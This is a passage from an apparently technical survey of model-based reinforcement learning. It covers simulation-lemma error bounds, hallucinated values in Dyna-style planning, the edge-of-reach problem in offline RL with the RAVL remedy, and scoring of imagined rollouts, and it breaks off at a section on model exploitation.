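Self-imitation depends on ranking rollouts correctly, and Nijjer's first scoring rule often ranked them incorrectly. It added the discounted predicted rewards over 15 steps to the critic's value of the last state. In LavaGap, where stepping into lava ends the episode, a typical episode lasts about 10 steps. In 99.7% of the imagined rollouts, the episode ended before step 15, but the world model kept generating states and the rule counted their rewards and values. Its ranking was close to random, and in between 10% and 38% of the rollouts that the actor copied, the agent had walked into lava.

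Weighting the rewards by the probability that the episode was still running caused the opposite problem in tasks with longer episodes. A rollout that reached the goal lost its final reward and any value after it, while one that didn't reach the goal kept the critic's optimistic estimate. The ranking of rollouts was now almost exactly backwards, and using the exact lambda-return didn't help.

The rule that worked gives priority to rewards the rollout has already achieved. If $p_t$ is the probability that the rollout reaches step $t$, found by multiplying all earlier continuation probabilities, the score is

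$$10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[G > 0.3] + G + \gamma^H p_H V(s_H), \qquad G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t p_t \hat{r}_t .$$

The first term adds 10 points if the achieved reward $G$ exceeds 0.3. Suppose three rollouts each last 15 steps, with $\gamma = 0.997$ and a critic value of 0.95 at each final state.

| Rollout | Reward plus final value | Nijjer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 0.9 at the goal at step 10, then ends | 1.78 | 10.87 |
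| Wanders without reward | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Walks into lava at step 6 | 0.91 | 0 |

The original rule doesn't distinguish wandering from death because it counts future reward even after the agent dies. Without the bonus of 10, the corrected rule would score the successful rollout at 0.87, just below the wandering one.

On test rollouts from both short and long tasks, the new rule separated successes from failures perfectly. Nijjer also used self-imitation throughout training to keep the agent from forgetting old skills. After learning LavaGap, the agent met the required return in 27%, 19% and 42% of evaluations with the original rule, compared with 95%, 100% and 67% with the new one.

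## How model errors add up to value errors

A world model can repeat a small error at every imagined step, so the resulting error in a value can be many times larger. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning theory, gives an upper bound on the difference between a policy's value in the model and its real value, based on the largest errors in the model's rewards and transitions.

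### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version of the lemma for environments with a finite number of states. They used it to work out how many times their algorithm must visit a state before its estimates there are accurate enough to use. They require every predicted reward and every transition probability to be within $\alpha$ of the true one, then calculate how small $\alpha$ must be to keep all values within a chosen error. Halving that error requires an $\alpha$ about a quarter as large, and their guarantee then needs about sixteen times as many visits to each state.

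Later work replaced the limit on each probability with a limit on the whole distribution of next states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this version for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left| V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s) \right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest reward error in any state, and the transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest $L_1$ distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If the environment moves to two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2. Only half of that, 0.1, is probability assigned to the wrong state, which is why there is a 2 in the denominator.

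The proof starts from the Bellman equations of the environment, $V = R + \gamma P V$, and of the model, $\hat{V} = \hat{R} + \gamma \hat{P} \hat{V}$, where $P$ and $\hat{P}$ contain the next-state probabilities under the policy. The difference between them has three parts:

$$V - \hat{V} = (R - \hat{R}) + \gamma (P - \hat{P}) V + \gamma \hat{P} (V - \hat{V}).$$

The first part is at most $\epsilon_R$. In the second, the model misplaces at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability, and no two states differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma\epsilon_T / 2(1-\gamma)$. The third is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in any state. Together they give

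$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, or roughly the number of future steps that matter. A reward error costs at most $\epsilon_R$ on each of these steps. A transition error can also occur on each of them, but it puts the agent in the wrong state, which can cost all the reward still to come. That reward can itself be as large as the effective horizon, so the transition term grows with the horizon's square. With both errors at 0.01, the bound grows quickly with the discount factor:

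| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Reward term | Transition term | Sum | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 3.3 | 553.9 | 557.2 | 209.4 |

At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the lemma allows an error larger than any possible value, so it rules nothing out.

### A tighter version

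Lobel and Parr trace this excess to the way the proof counts misplaced probability. With $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, it adds another 0.5% at every step, which comes to 150% after 300 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and imagined state distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, so at least 22% remains after 300 steps. Their bound is

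$$\left| V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s) \right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

This bound never exceeds the largest possible value, and no better bound exists for the same two error measures. Lobel and Parr prove this by constructing an environment and a model whose values differ by exactly this amount. In the environment, a state gives a reward of 1 forever. In the model, the same state gives $1-\epsilon_R$ and leads with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ to a state that never gives a reward. A continuation predictor makes the same kind of error when it outputs 0.995 for an episode that never ends, so an ordinary mistake can produce the worst case.

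Most transition errors do less damage. In slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes the lemma as an exact equation for a known reward function, in which the transition error appears only multiplied by the values of the next states. If a model moves 10% of the probability from a state worth 50 to one worth 51, the expected next value changes by 0.1. Moving the same probability from a state worth 0 to one worth 100 changes it by 10, although the $L_1$ distance is 0.2 in both cases.

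### Measuring how far the predicted state is from the real one

The $L_1$ distance is also a poor measure for continuous states. If a deterministic model predicts a joint angle of 0.501 and the real angle is 0.500, the two distributions don't overlap, so their distance is 2, the maximum. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is 0.001.

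A small distance between states limits the error in values only if nearby states have similar futures. A function's Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the largest factor by which the function can increase the distance between two inputs. If each prediction is off by at most $\Delta$ and the transitions have Lipschitz constant $K$, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\Delta \left( 1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1} \right).$$

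With $\Delta = 0.01$, the error after 15 steps is at most 0.02 for $K = 0.5$, 0.15 for $K = 1$, and 0.72 for $K = 1.2$. Asadi and colleagues show that $K$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. A smooth model can therefore limit compounding errors even if the environment isn't smooth.

For values, they consider an environment with a single action and assume that the model uses the true reward function, which has Lipschitz constant $K_R$. The value error is then at most

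$$\frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)},$$

as long as $\gamma K$ is below 1. This bound is exact for some linear, deterministic environments. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes compounding error that grows with the square of the horizon as a major issue in model learning, and presents a Lipschitz constraint on the model as one way to reduce it.

### Adding a learned reward

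Agents such as DreamerV3 also learn the reward. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the analysis to this case. They assume deterministic dynamics and a policy that picks one action per state. The dynamics, reward and policy have Lipschitz constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ are the largest one-step errors over all states and actions. If $\gamma L_f (1+L_\pi) < 1$, the policy's returns $J$ in the environment and $\hat{J}$ in the model satisfy

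$$\left| J - \hat{J} \right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\right)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The factor $1+L_\pi$ appears because an agent in a slightly wrong state also chooses a slightly wrong action. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = L_\pi = 0.5$, $L_r = 1$, and both errors are 0.01. The condition holds, since $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.675$. The reward term is $0.01/0.1 = 0.1$, and the dynamics term is

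$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 \times 1.5}{0.1 \times 0.325} \times 0.01 \approx 0.415.$$

The returns can therefore differ by at most about 0.515. If $L_f$ were 0.7, the dynamics term would be about 2.45. At 0.75, the condition fails and the bound does not apply. Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

The condition excludes some very simple problems. Suppose the next state is $s + a$ and the policy chooses $a = -0.5s$. Each step then halves any error in the state. But $L_f$ is 1 and $L_\pi$ is 0.5, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the condition's left side is 1.35. The bound adds the effect of the action to that of the state, even when the two partly cancel, as they do here.

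Parts of this result appear in earlier work. The simulation lemma has separate terms for reward and transition errors. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes a known reward and derives a very similar dynamics term, which includes the policy's Lipschitz constants. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) combines a cost error with a Wasserstein transition error, but for the best achievable average cost. Timor and colleagues combine these elements for the discounted return of a given policy.

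### How loose the bound is

Timor and colleagues compared the bound with the actual difference in return in 525 configurations, each with an environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. In 150 of them, the dynamics and reward met the smoothness assumptions everywhere. The other 375 were linear control problems with a quadratic reward, which met these assumptions only within a limited region. No configuration violated the bound, but a correct proof guarantees this wherever its assumptions hold, so the looseness of the bound is more informative. The median ratio of the bound to the actual difference was about 286 in the first group, 29 in the second, and 65 overall. In the tightest case, the bound was almost equal to the actual difference.

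A designer can't use such a bound to predict the value error or to choose between two models. With this much variation, the model with the smaller bound may have the larger error. Computing the bound also requires the model's largest error over all states and actions, which can't be determined from a test set for a neural network. A sufficiently small bound would still guarantee a small value error, but few practical models are likely to have a bound that small.

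The formula is more useful for showing which properties make errors accumulate. Timor and colleagues recommend state representations in which the learned dynamics, reward and policy have low Lipschitz constants. Their proof uses the constants of the true dynamics and reward, but it also works with the environment and model swapped, in which case it uses those of the learned dynamics and reward. They caution that a smoother representation can make one-step predictions worse, which may cancel the benefit. For example, a smooth model will predict a contact sensor poorly when a robot's foot lands.

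### Noisy rewards and biased rewards

Random reward errors can cancel out, but the bound treats them like any other reward error. Timor and colleagues show this cancellation for REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a policy by making actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed. If each reward contains independent noise with an average of zero, the expected policy gradient doesn't change. The noise adds variance, but the upper limit on this extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

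If the errors are systematic, more rollouts don't remove them. Let $B(\theta)$ be the expected discounted sum of reward errors under a policy with parameters $\theta$. With $K$ rollouts, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{\text{variance of one rollout's estimate}}{K} + \left\lVert \nabla_\theta B(\theta) \right\rVert^2 .$$

Only the first term shrinks as $K$ grows. The second depends on how the total error changes with the policy. If the predictor overestimates every reward by 0.1 and all rollouts have the same length, the total error is the same for every policy, so the second term is zero. A critic trained on the same rewards would still learn values that are too high. If the predictor overestimates only the reward for one action, the gradient is biased toward that action however many rollouts the agent uses.

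A trained reward predictor's errors are usually systematic, since it always outputs the same reward for the same state and action. Zero-mean noise better describes errors in the labels, such as inconsistent human ratings. Both results also assume that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, so they don't cover errors in imagined states.

Timor and colleagues also compare buying a few accurate labels with buying many cheaper, noisier ones. On a fixed budget, paying twice as much per rollout halves the number of rollouts, so it lowers the upper bound on the extra variance only if it cuts the noise variance by more than half. Averaging two independent people's ratings of each rollout cuts the noise variance exactly in half, so it is no better or worse than getting one rating each for twice as many rollouts.

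### Dividing a data budget

A designer may also have to choose between collecting more transitions and labelling more rewards. This matters when rewards need human judgement. In most simulated tasks, each real step supplies both. Timor and colleagues assume that the two errors fall as powers of the number of samples, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \propto N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} \propto N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$. For a fixed budget, the bound is then smallest when

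$$\frac{\text{spending on transitions}}{\text{spending on labels}} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\text{dynamics term}}{\text{reward term}}.$$

The two terms on the right are the terms of the bound, and they depend on how many samples of each kind the designer buys, so the designer has to solve for both sides together. With the constants from the earlier example, the dynamics term is about 4.15 times the reward term when the two errors are equal. Suppose each error halves when its data doubles, the errors are equal at equal sample sizes, and the two kinds of sample cost the same. The best ratio is then $\sqrt{4.15}$, or about two transitions per reward label. If labels cost ten times as much as transitions, the best ratio is about 6.4 transitions per label.

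Timor and colleagues measured the exponents by training networks on between 2,000 and 200,000 samples to copy an artificial environment made of random neural networks. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. They suggest the reward was easier to learn because it is a single number, while the state had 12 dimensions. Lee and colleagues' results with DreamerV3 suggest that the pattern may be very different for rewards that occur on only a few steps.

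Timor and colleagues also tested the ratio. With the Lipschitz constants from the bound, the formula overestimated the best ratio by a median factor of about 2,000 across 30 linear control problems. In 18 artificial nonlinear cases, they replaced these constants with measurements of how much the values responded to each error, and the median discrepancy fell to about 5%. But these measurements require evaluating the policy under altered dynamics and rewards, which they say may be impractical at scale.

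### The critic's own error

All these bounds compare the exact values or returns of the same policy in two environments. A critic is only an approximation of the values in the model, so its total error has two parts:

$$\left| V^\pi(s) - V_{\text{critic}}(s) \right| \le \left| V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s) \right| + \left| \hat{V}^\pi(s) - V_{\text{critic}}(s) \right|.$$

A critic's error has two parts. The first is the difference between a state's true value and its exact value in the model, and the second is the difference between that exact value and the critic's output. Bounds such as the simulation lemma limit only the first part. The second comes from imperfect fitting and from bootstrapping on the critic's own estimates. Suppose a state's true value is 10, its exact value in the model is 10.3, and the critic outputs 15. The simulation lemma can account for 0.3 of this error, but not the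 other 4.7, even if a designer found the model's largest errors and made the bound exact. A perfect model removes the first part, but the critic can still fail because of the states it bootstraps from.

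## Bootstrapping from states whose values are never corrected

If the state where a transition ends has a wrong value, bootstrapping passes the error back to the state where the transition starts, until the agent also updates the later state. An agent learning from real experience usually makes that update, because after entering a state it has to leave it, which produces a transition starting from that state.

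Imagined data can contain states that appear only at the end of a transition. No update compares the critic's values for these states with a reward, so the values depend on the critic's initial weights and on how it generalises from other states. Every target that uses such a value passes its error on to states that the agent really visits. This happens when the model generates a state that doesn't exist, but also with a perfect model if every rollout that reaches a certain state stops there.

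### Hallucinated states

Suppose the agent in the corridor from A through B and C to the goal can now walk left as well as right. Walking left from B leads back to A, but the model wrongly predicts that it leads to X, a state that doesn't exist and whose untrained value happens to be 2. The model correctly predicts a reward of 0 for this step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a planning update gives "left" at B a value of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, while "right" has its correct value of 0.9, so the agent now turns back at B. Planning also spreads the error to A, whose value rises from 0.81 to $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$.

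Real experience corrects this only slowly. When the agent walks left from B, it arrives at A, and the real update lowers the value of "left" to $0.9 \times 1.62$, or about 1.46, which is still higher than 0.9. More real steps would lower it further, but each planning update that repeats the wrong prediction resets it to 1.8. A tabular model would record the true outcome after one real step, but a neural network can keep making the mistake because it fits the same weights to all its transitions. The agent also can never visit X to find out what it is worth.

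Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that such errors are one reason Dyna fails with imperfect models. According to their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, planning impedes learning if it moves the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. They also call a state's value hallucinated if the agent can reach the state but visits it too rarely to train the value. The work appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2024. The University of Alberta master's thesis *Chasing Hallucinated Value* presents the same hypothesis and tests it on similar tasks.

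A state's hallucinated value can also be too low. The agent then avoids the action that seems to lead to that state, so it doesn't collect the real transition that would correct the model. Similarly, Sutton's agent never found the new shortcut.

### Four versions of Dyna

The hypothesis implies that some versions of Dyna are safer than others. Most use a successor model, which predicts what follows a state and an action. A predecessor model takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the previous state and the reward. With either kind of model, the agent can bootstrap after one step or first add up the predicted rewards over several steps. Aminmansour and colleagues compare all four combinations.

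| Version | Value that changes | Value in the target | Can hallucinated values reach real states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | The latest state in the rollout | The simulated state after it | Yes, but planning can also correct simulated states |
| Multi-step successor | The real state at the start | The simulated state at the end | Yes, and planning doesn't correct simulated states |
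| One-step predecessor | The earliest state in the rollout | The state after it, which may be simulated | Yes, unless the agent goes back only one step |
| Multi-step predecessor | The earliest state in the rollout | The real state at the end | No |

In the corridor, the multi-step predecessor version could start from C, whose value is 1. The model predicts that the agent came from B, and before that from A, with no reward on either step. The target for A is then $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$, which is correct. If the model instead predicts that the agent reached B from X, the update moves the value of X from 2 towards $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. When values are stored in a table, this update leaves the values of real states unchanged.

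The one-step predecessor version makes the same update at X. If it then goes back another step and the model predicts that A came before X, the target for A uses the value of X, which is still close to 2 if the step size is small. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already suggested that updating the values of simulated states might be safer than using those values as targets.

Targets can still be wrong when bootstrapping only from real states. If the predecessor model wrongly predicts that the agent can reach C directly from A, the target for A is 0.9 instead of 0.81, although both states are real. Errors in predicted rewards also affect the target. With a neural network, changing the value of X can also change the values of nearby real states. Aminmansour and colleagues expect this to do less harm than a wrong target for a real state, as long as the network is flexible enough to fit X and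 the real states separately.

All four versions keep a queue of trajectories and extend the one with the highest priority. The priority is the size of the last update's error, multiplied by $\beta$ once for each simulated step. The agent drops a trajectory when its priority falls below 0.01. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the error stays at 1, this happens after seven steps. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent never extends a simulated trajectory, so the one-step predecessor version bootstraps only from real states. Aminmansour and colleagues test this setting as a fifth method.

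### BorderWorld

Aminmansour and colleagues designed BorderWorld, a grid of 42 by 42 squares, to test the hypothesis. The agent moves north, south, east or west and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the centre. A border that the agent can't enter runs around the edge. In most of the grid, moving west lowers the agent's horizontal coordinate by one, so a neural network is likely to predict the same change even when the border blocks the move, which would place the agent inside the border.

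The experiment used a model that was perfect except for this error, and all values were initially set to 1. The border therefore had about the same value as a square next to the goal. Each agent kept its values in a table and took 250,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

The three versions that can bootstrap from simulated states earned some reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, they had high values for real squares near the border. Only the goal gives a reward, so these values must have come from the border. The agents moved towards the border instead of the goal. In the two affected one-step versions, the border's values had started to fall because the model also simulated moves back into the grid, but they fell too slowly to help. Both methods that bootstrap only from real states earned much more reward.

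BorderWorld shows that the mechanism can ruin learning, but Aminmansour and colleagues chose both the model error and the misleading initial values. They therefore also ran experiments on three standard tasks: balancing a pole (Cartpole), crossing a plane with costly puddles (Puddleworld) and catching falling objects (Catcher). In these tasks, the models were neural networks trained on 100,000 transitions from a partly random policy, and the initial values were random.

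With these models fixed, the multi-step predecessor version did best of the four. The other three did worse than plain Q-learning in Puddleworld and Catcher. All the agents made the same kind of update on real experience, so the planning itself hurt performance. In Cartpole, only the multi-step successor version did worse than Q-learning.

It is less clear how much of the multi-step predecessor version's advantage comes from avoiding hallucinated values. The method that goes back only one step avoids them too, yet it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that it carried rewards back too slowly. Multi-step targets avoid this delay, which could help even if no values were hallucinated. The benchmark experiments also didn't directly measure how often agents bootstrapped from states that don't exist.

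In another test, the models kept learning from new transitions, updating every 32 steps. The multi-step predecessor version still performed best in Puddleworld and Catcher. In Cartpole, the one-step successor version also did well, but only with $\beta = 0$. Further training generally helped the successor models more than the predecessor models, and it made some predecessor methods much worse.

### Why predecessor models are hard to learn

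Predicting the previous state is difficult partly because several states can lead to the same one. Suppose the agent is on square 1 of a corridor, next to a wall, and its last action was "left". It may have come from square 2 or walked into the wall from square 1. If both are equally common in the data, a network trained with squared error predicts a previous position of 1.5, where the agent never was. The correct prediction also depends on the policy. As the agent learns not to walk into the wall, the average moves towards 2, although the environment hasn't changed. A successor model doesn't have this second problem because the result of an action in a given state doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it.

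Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided the problem by collecting the models' initial data with a fixed policy, and they left open how best to train a predecessor model. Their planning step also simulates every possible action. Cartpole, Puddleworld and Catcher have only a few actions, but a robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so the method would need another way to choose which actions to simulate.

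The multi-step versions must also handle outdated actions. A trajectory may contain an action that the agent no longer considers best, and the rewards after it then belong to a different policy. In the main experiments, the agent used only the part of each trajectory that matched its current policy. With a stricter rule that discarded the whole trajectory, the one-step predecessor method overtook the multi-step version in BorderWorld. Aminmansour and colleagues attribute this to the one-step methods making about five times as many updates under the stricter rule.

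### States at the edge of reach

A perfect model would remove hallucinated states, but the agent could still use values it never trained. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a second source of untrained values in offline learning.

A model is meant to let an offline agent try, in imagination, actions that its dataset doesn't contain. Most offline model-based methods follow MBPO and stop their rollouts after a few steps to limit model error, so the agent can try any action at every state of a rollout except the last.

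This is harmless if another rollout passes through the same state earlier. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if no rollout can do so. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ after $t$ steps from a state in the dataset. For rollouts of $k$ steps, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \quad \text{but} \quad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for every } \pi \text{ and every } t < k .$$

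If transitions are random, a small threshold replaces the zero.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of numbered squares, at most one square per step. The dataset covers squares 0 to 10, and imagined rollouts start from those squares and last five steps. The agent can reach square 14 in four steps and try an action there, but it can reach square 15 only on the fifth step, when the rollout ends. The value of square 15 therefore appears in the target for square 14, but training never updates it. If that value is too high by 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is 9 at square 14 and about 5.9 at square 10. The actor then learns to move towards square 15, so the critic's targets use the value of square 15 more often.

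If the values were stored in a table, the error would shrink with distance from the edge, but with a neural network it can grow without limit, as in van Hasselt and colleagues' example with a single weight. Training the network to output a higher value at square 14 can also raise its output at square 15, which raises the next target for square 14.

An online agent that overestimates square 15 can walk there and see what happens next. The square then enters its replay buffer, and later rollouts can start from it. An offline agent's dataset never changes, so square 15 stays at the edge however long training lasts.

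### Offline learning with the true simulator

Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the environment's simulator, keeping the short rollouts and changing nothing else. Many offline methods, including MOBILE, subtract a penalty from imagined rewards where the model is uncertain. The simulator has no such uncertainty, so the penalty becomes zero. If model error were the only problem, the agents should have done at least as well as before.

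The table shows average scores over six seeds on D4RL datasets, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. It also includes RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. "Mixed" datasets contain the replay buffer of an agent that was still learning.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
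| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

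With the simulator, MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which is true on five of the nine datasets. On two of the HalfCheetah datasets, the scores hardly changed.

They also claim that the result applies to every method that penalises model uncertainty, because all such methods become the same algorithm without the penalties. The claim holds only for methods with similarly short rollouts. They include MOReL in this group, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can use rollouts of up to 500 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value 500 steps away has a weight of less than 1%.

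Online agents did not collapse in this way when Palenicek and colleagues, and later Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, replaced the agents' learned models with simulators. This fits the explanation, since an online agent can visit the states whose values it overestimates and correct those values.

### Correcting 0.4% of states

The simulator test rules out model error but doesn't show that edge-of-reach states caused the collapse. To examine this, Sims and colleagues trained an agent with the true transitions in a simple environment where the state is a point on a plane and each action moves that point. Rollouts started in a square around the centre and lasted 10 steps, while full episodes lasted 30.

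Performance improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to move toward places where the agent had no data, and after about 160 epochs it reached edge-of-reach states. From then on the critic's values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the experiment but gave the critic the correct values at edge-of-reach states. The correction affected only 0.4% of the states in training, but the agent now learned the task. So in this environment, the wrong values at those few states were enough to cause the whole failure. The correction isn't available in practice because it requires knowing the true values and which states are edge-of-reach.

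For D4RL, the evidence is less direct. With a learned model and no penalties, the critic's values on Walker2d medium-expert grew beyond $10^{10}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, so exaggerated rewards could explain this only if they reached about $10^8$ per step. The average reward in the model was 3.96, the same as with the true dynamics. Predicted and true rewards were also close in the two other datasets that Sims and colleagues checked. The model predicted 4.89 on HalfCheetah medium, where the true reward was 5.01, and 2.37 on Hopper mixed, where it was 2.44.

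These figures rule out wrong rewards as the cause, but not wrong states. A learned model can also end a rollout in a state that doesn't exist, and the untrained value of that state would have the same effect. With a learned model, both kinds of untrained state may therefore contribute to the explosion.

### RAVL: taking the lowest of several critics

Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), needs no list of edge-of-reach states. It trains $N$ critics and uses the lowest of their values in every target:

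$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s', \pi(s')) .$$

The critics start with different weights, and training brings their values together only where they have data. At an edge-of-reach state, the lowest value can therefore be far below the others. If three critics output 9.8, 10.0 and 10.1 for a familiar state, the minimum is 9.8, close to the average. If they output 3, 10 and 25 for an edge-of-reach state, the minimum is 3, which makes the actor less likely to go there. In the experiment on the plane, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL learned as well as the agent with the corrected values.

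Soft Actor-Critic already takes the lower of two critics' estimates. RAVL uses 10 critics on all datasets except Hopper medium-expert, where it uses 30, and an extra loss term keeps the critics from becoming too similar. Even 100 critics increased the running time by only about 1%. But, like STEVE's weights, the minimum doesn't correct an error that the whole ensemble shares.

RAVL borrows this technique from EDAC, a model-free offline method. In EDAC, taking the lowest value mainly discourages actions that differ from those in the dataset. RAVL's rollouts already contain the current policy's actions, so its critics' estimates differ mainly for states that the rollouts don't cover. The policy can therefore move further from the behaviour in the data. On HalfCheetah medium, for example, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

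RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned models and 96.0 with the simulator on the nine datasets in the table. Sims and colleagues also retuned the diversity term for the simulator, so the simulator wasn't the only change. MOBILE couldn't benefit from similar tuning because the strength of its penalty makes no difference when uncertainty is zero. With learned models on all 12 of their D4RL locomotion datasets, including those from random policies, RAVL averaged 77.3 and MOBILE 80.0. RAVL's main advantage is therefore that it still works when the model improves.

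They also added the minimum to an offline version of DreamerV2 that learns from images and uses five-step rollouts. The average score over eight datasets rose from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. Most of the gains came on datasets collected by one or two policies, which cover fewer states. Scores fell on the two mixed datasets.

### Did uncertainty penalties work by accident?

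Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties, which were designed to correct model errors, "accidentally" address the edge-of-reach problem. A model's uncertainty is usually higher far from the dataset, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalties make the agent less likely to visit those states.

As evidence, they compared the penalty in MOPO, an earlier method, with the disagreement among RAVL's critics. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium, so the penalty accounts for only about 24%, 18% and 7% of the variation in disagreement. The penalty is partly related to the edge of reach, but the relationship is loose enough that the penalty probably has other effects too.

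The simulator test is better evidence. It shows that agents with short rollouts need some correction even without model error, and with a learned model the penalty provides one. It doesn't show that the penalty has no effect on model errors. In the image experiments, RAVL did better with DreamerV2's uncertainty penalty than without it, so the critics' minimum didn't make the penalty redundant. Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem and say that RAVL was sufficient on D4RL because the models there are highly accurate over short rollouts. Other environments may require both corrections.

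Ni and colleagues instead tested much longer rollouts, which give the value at the end less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, only about 8% of an error in that value remains after 256 steps. Longer rollouts also cover more states, and the agent can update all of them. Their method, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 models and no uncertainty penalty. It continues each rollout until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, or until the episode ends. Many rollouts lasted between 64 and 512 steps.

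When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit so that rollouts stopped earlier, the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell.

| Rollouts stop when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| The highest level in the dataset | 80.1 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

In the worst cases, the critic's values were far too high. Growing model error can't explain this pattern, because the shorter rollouts stayed closer to states where the models agreed. The results support Sims and colleagues' account and extend it to learned models. The effect may be smaller than it appears, though, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the longest rollouts and kept them for the shorter ones.

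Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. On average across the locomotion datasets, the penalty didn't help. A weak one left the score at about 80, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4, as we'd expect if penalties only make up for short rollouts, since NEUBAY's are long. But a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random, so on these datasets it corrected something that longer rollouts didn't.

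## Model exploitation: when the policy seeks out the model's mistakes

An agent trained in a world model can learn values that are too high even if the model overestimates returns as often as it underestimates them. This happens because the actor shifts towards actions with high estimated values, and among equally good actions, those are the ones the model overestimates. Imagined rollouts then contain these actions more often, and the critic learns their inflated returns.

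### How zero-mean errors become optimistic values

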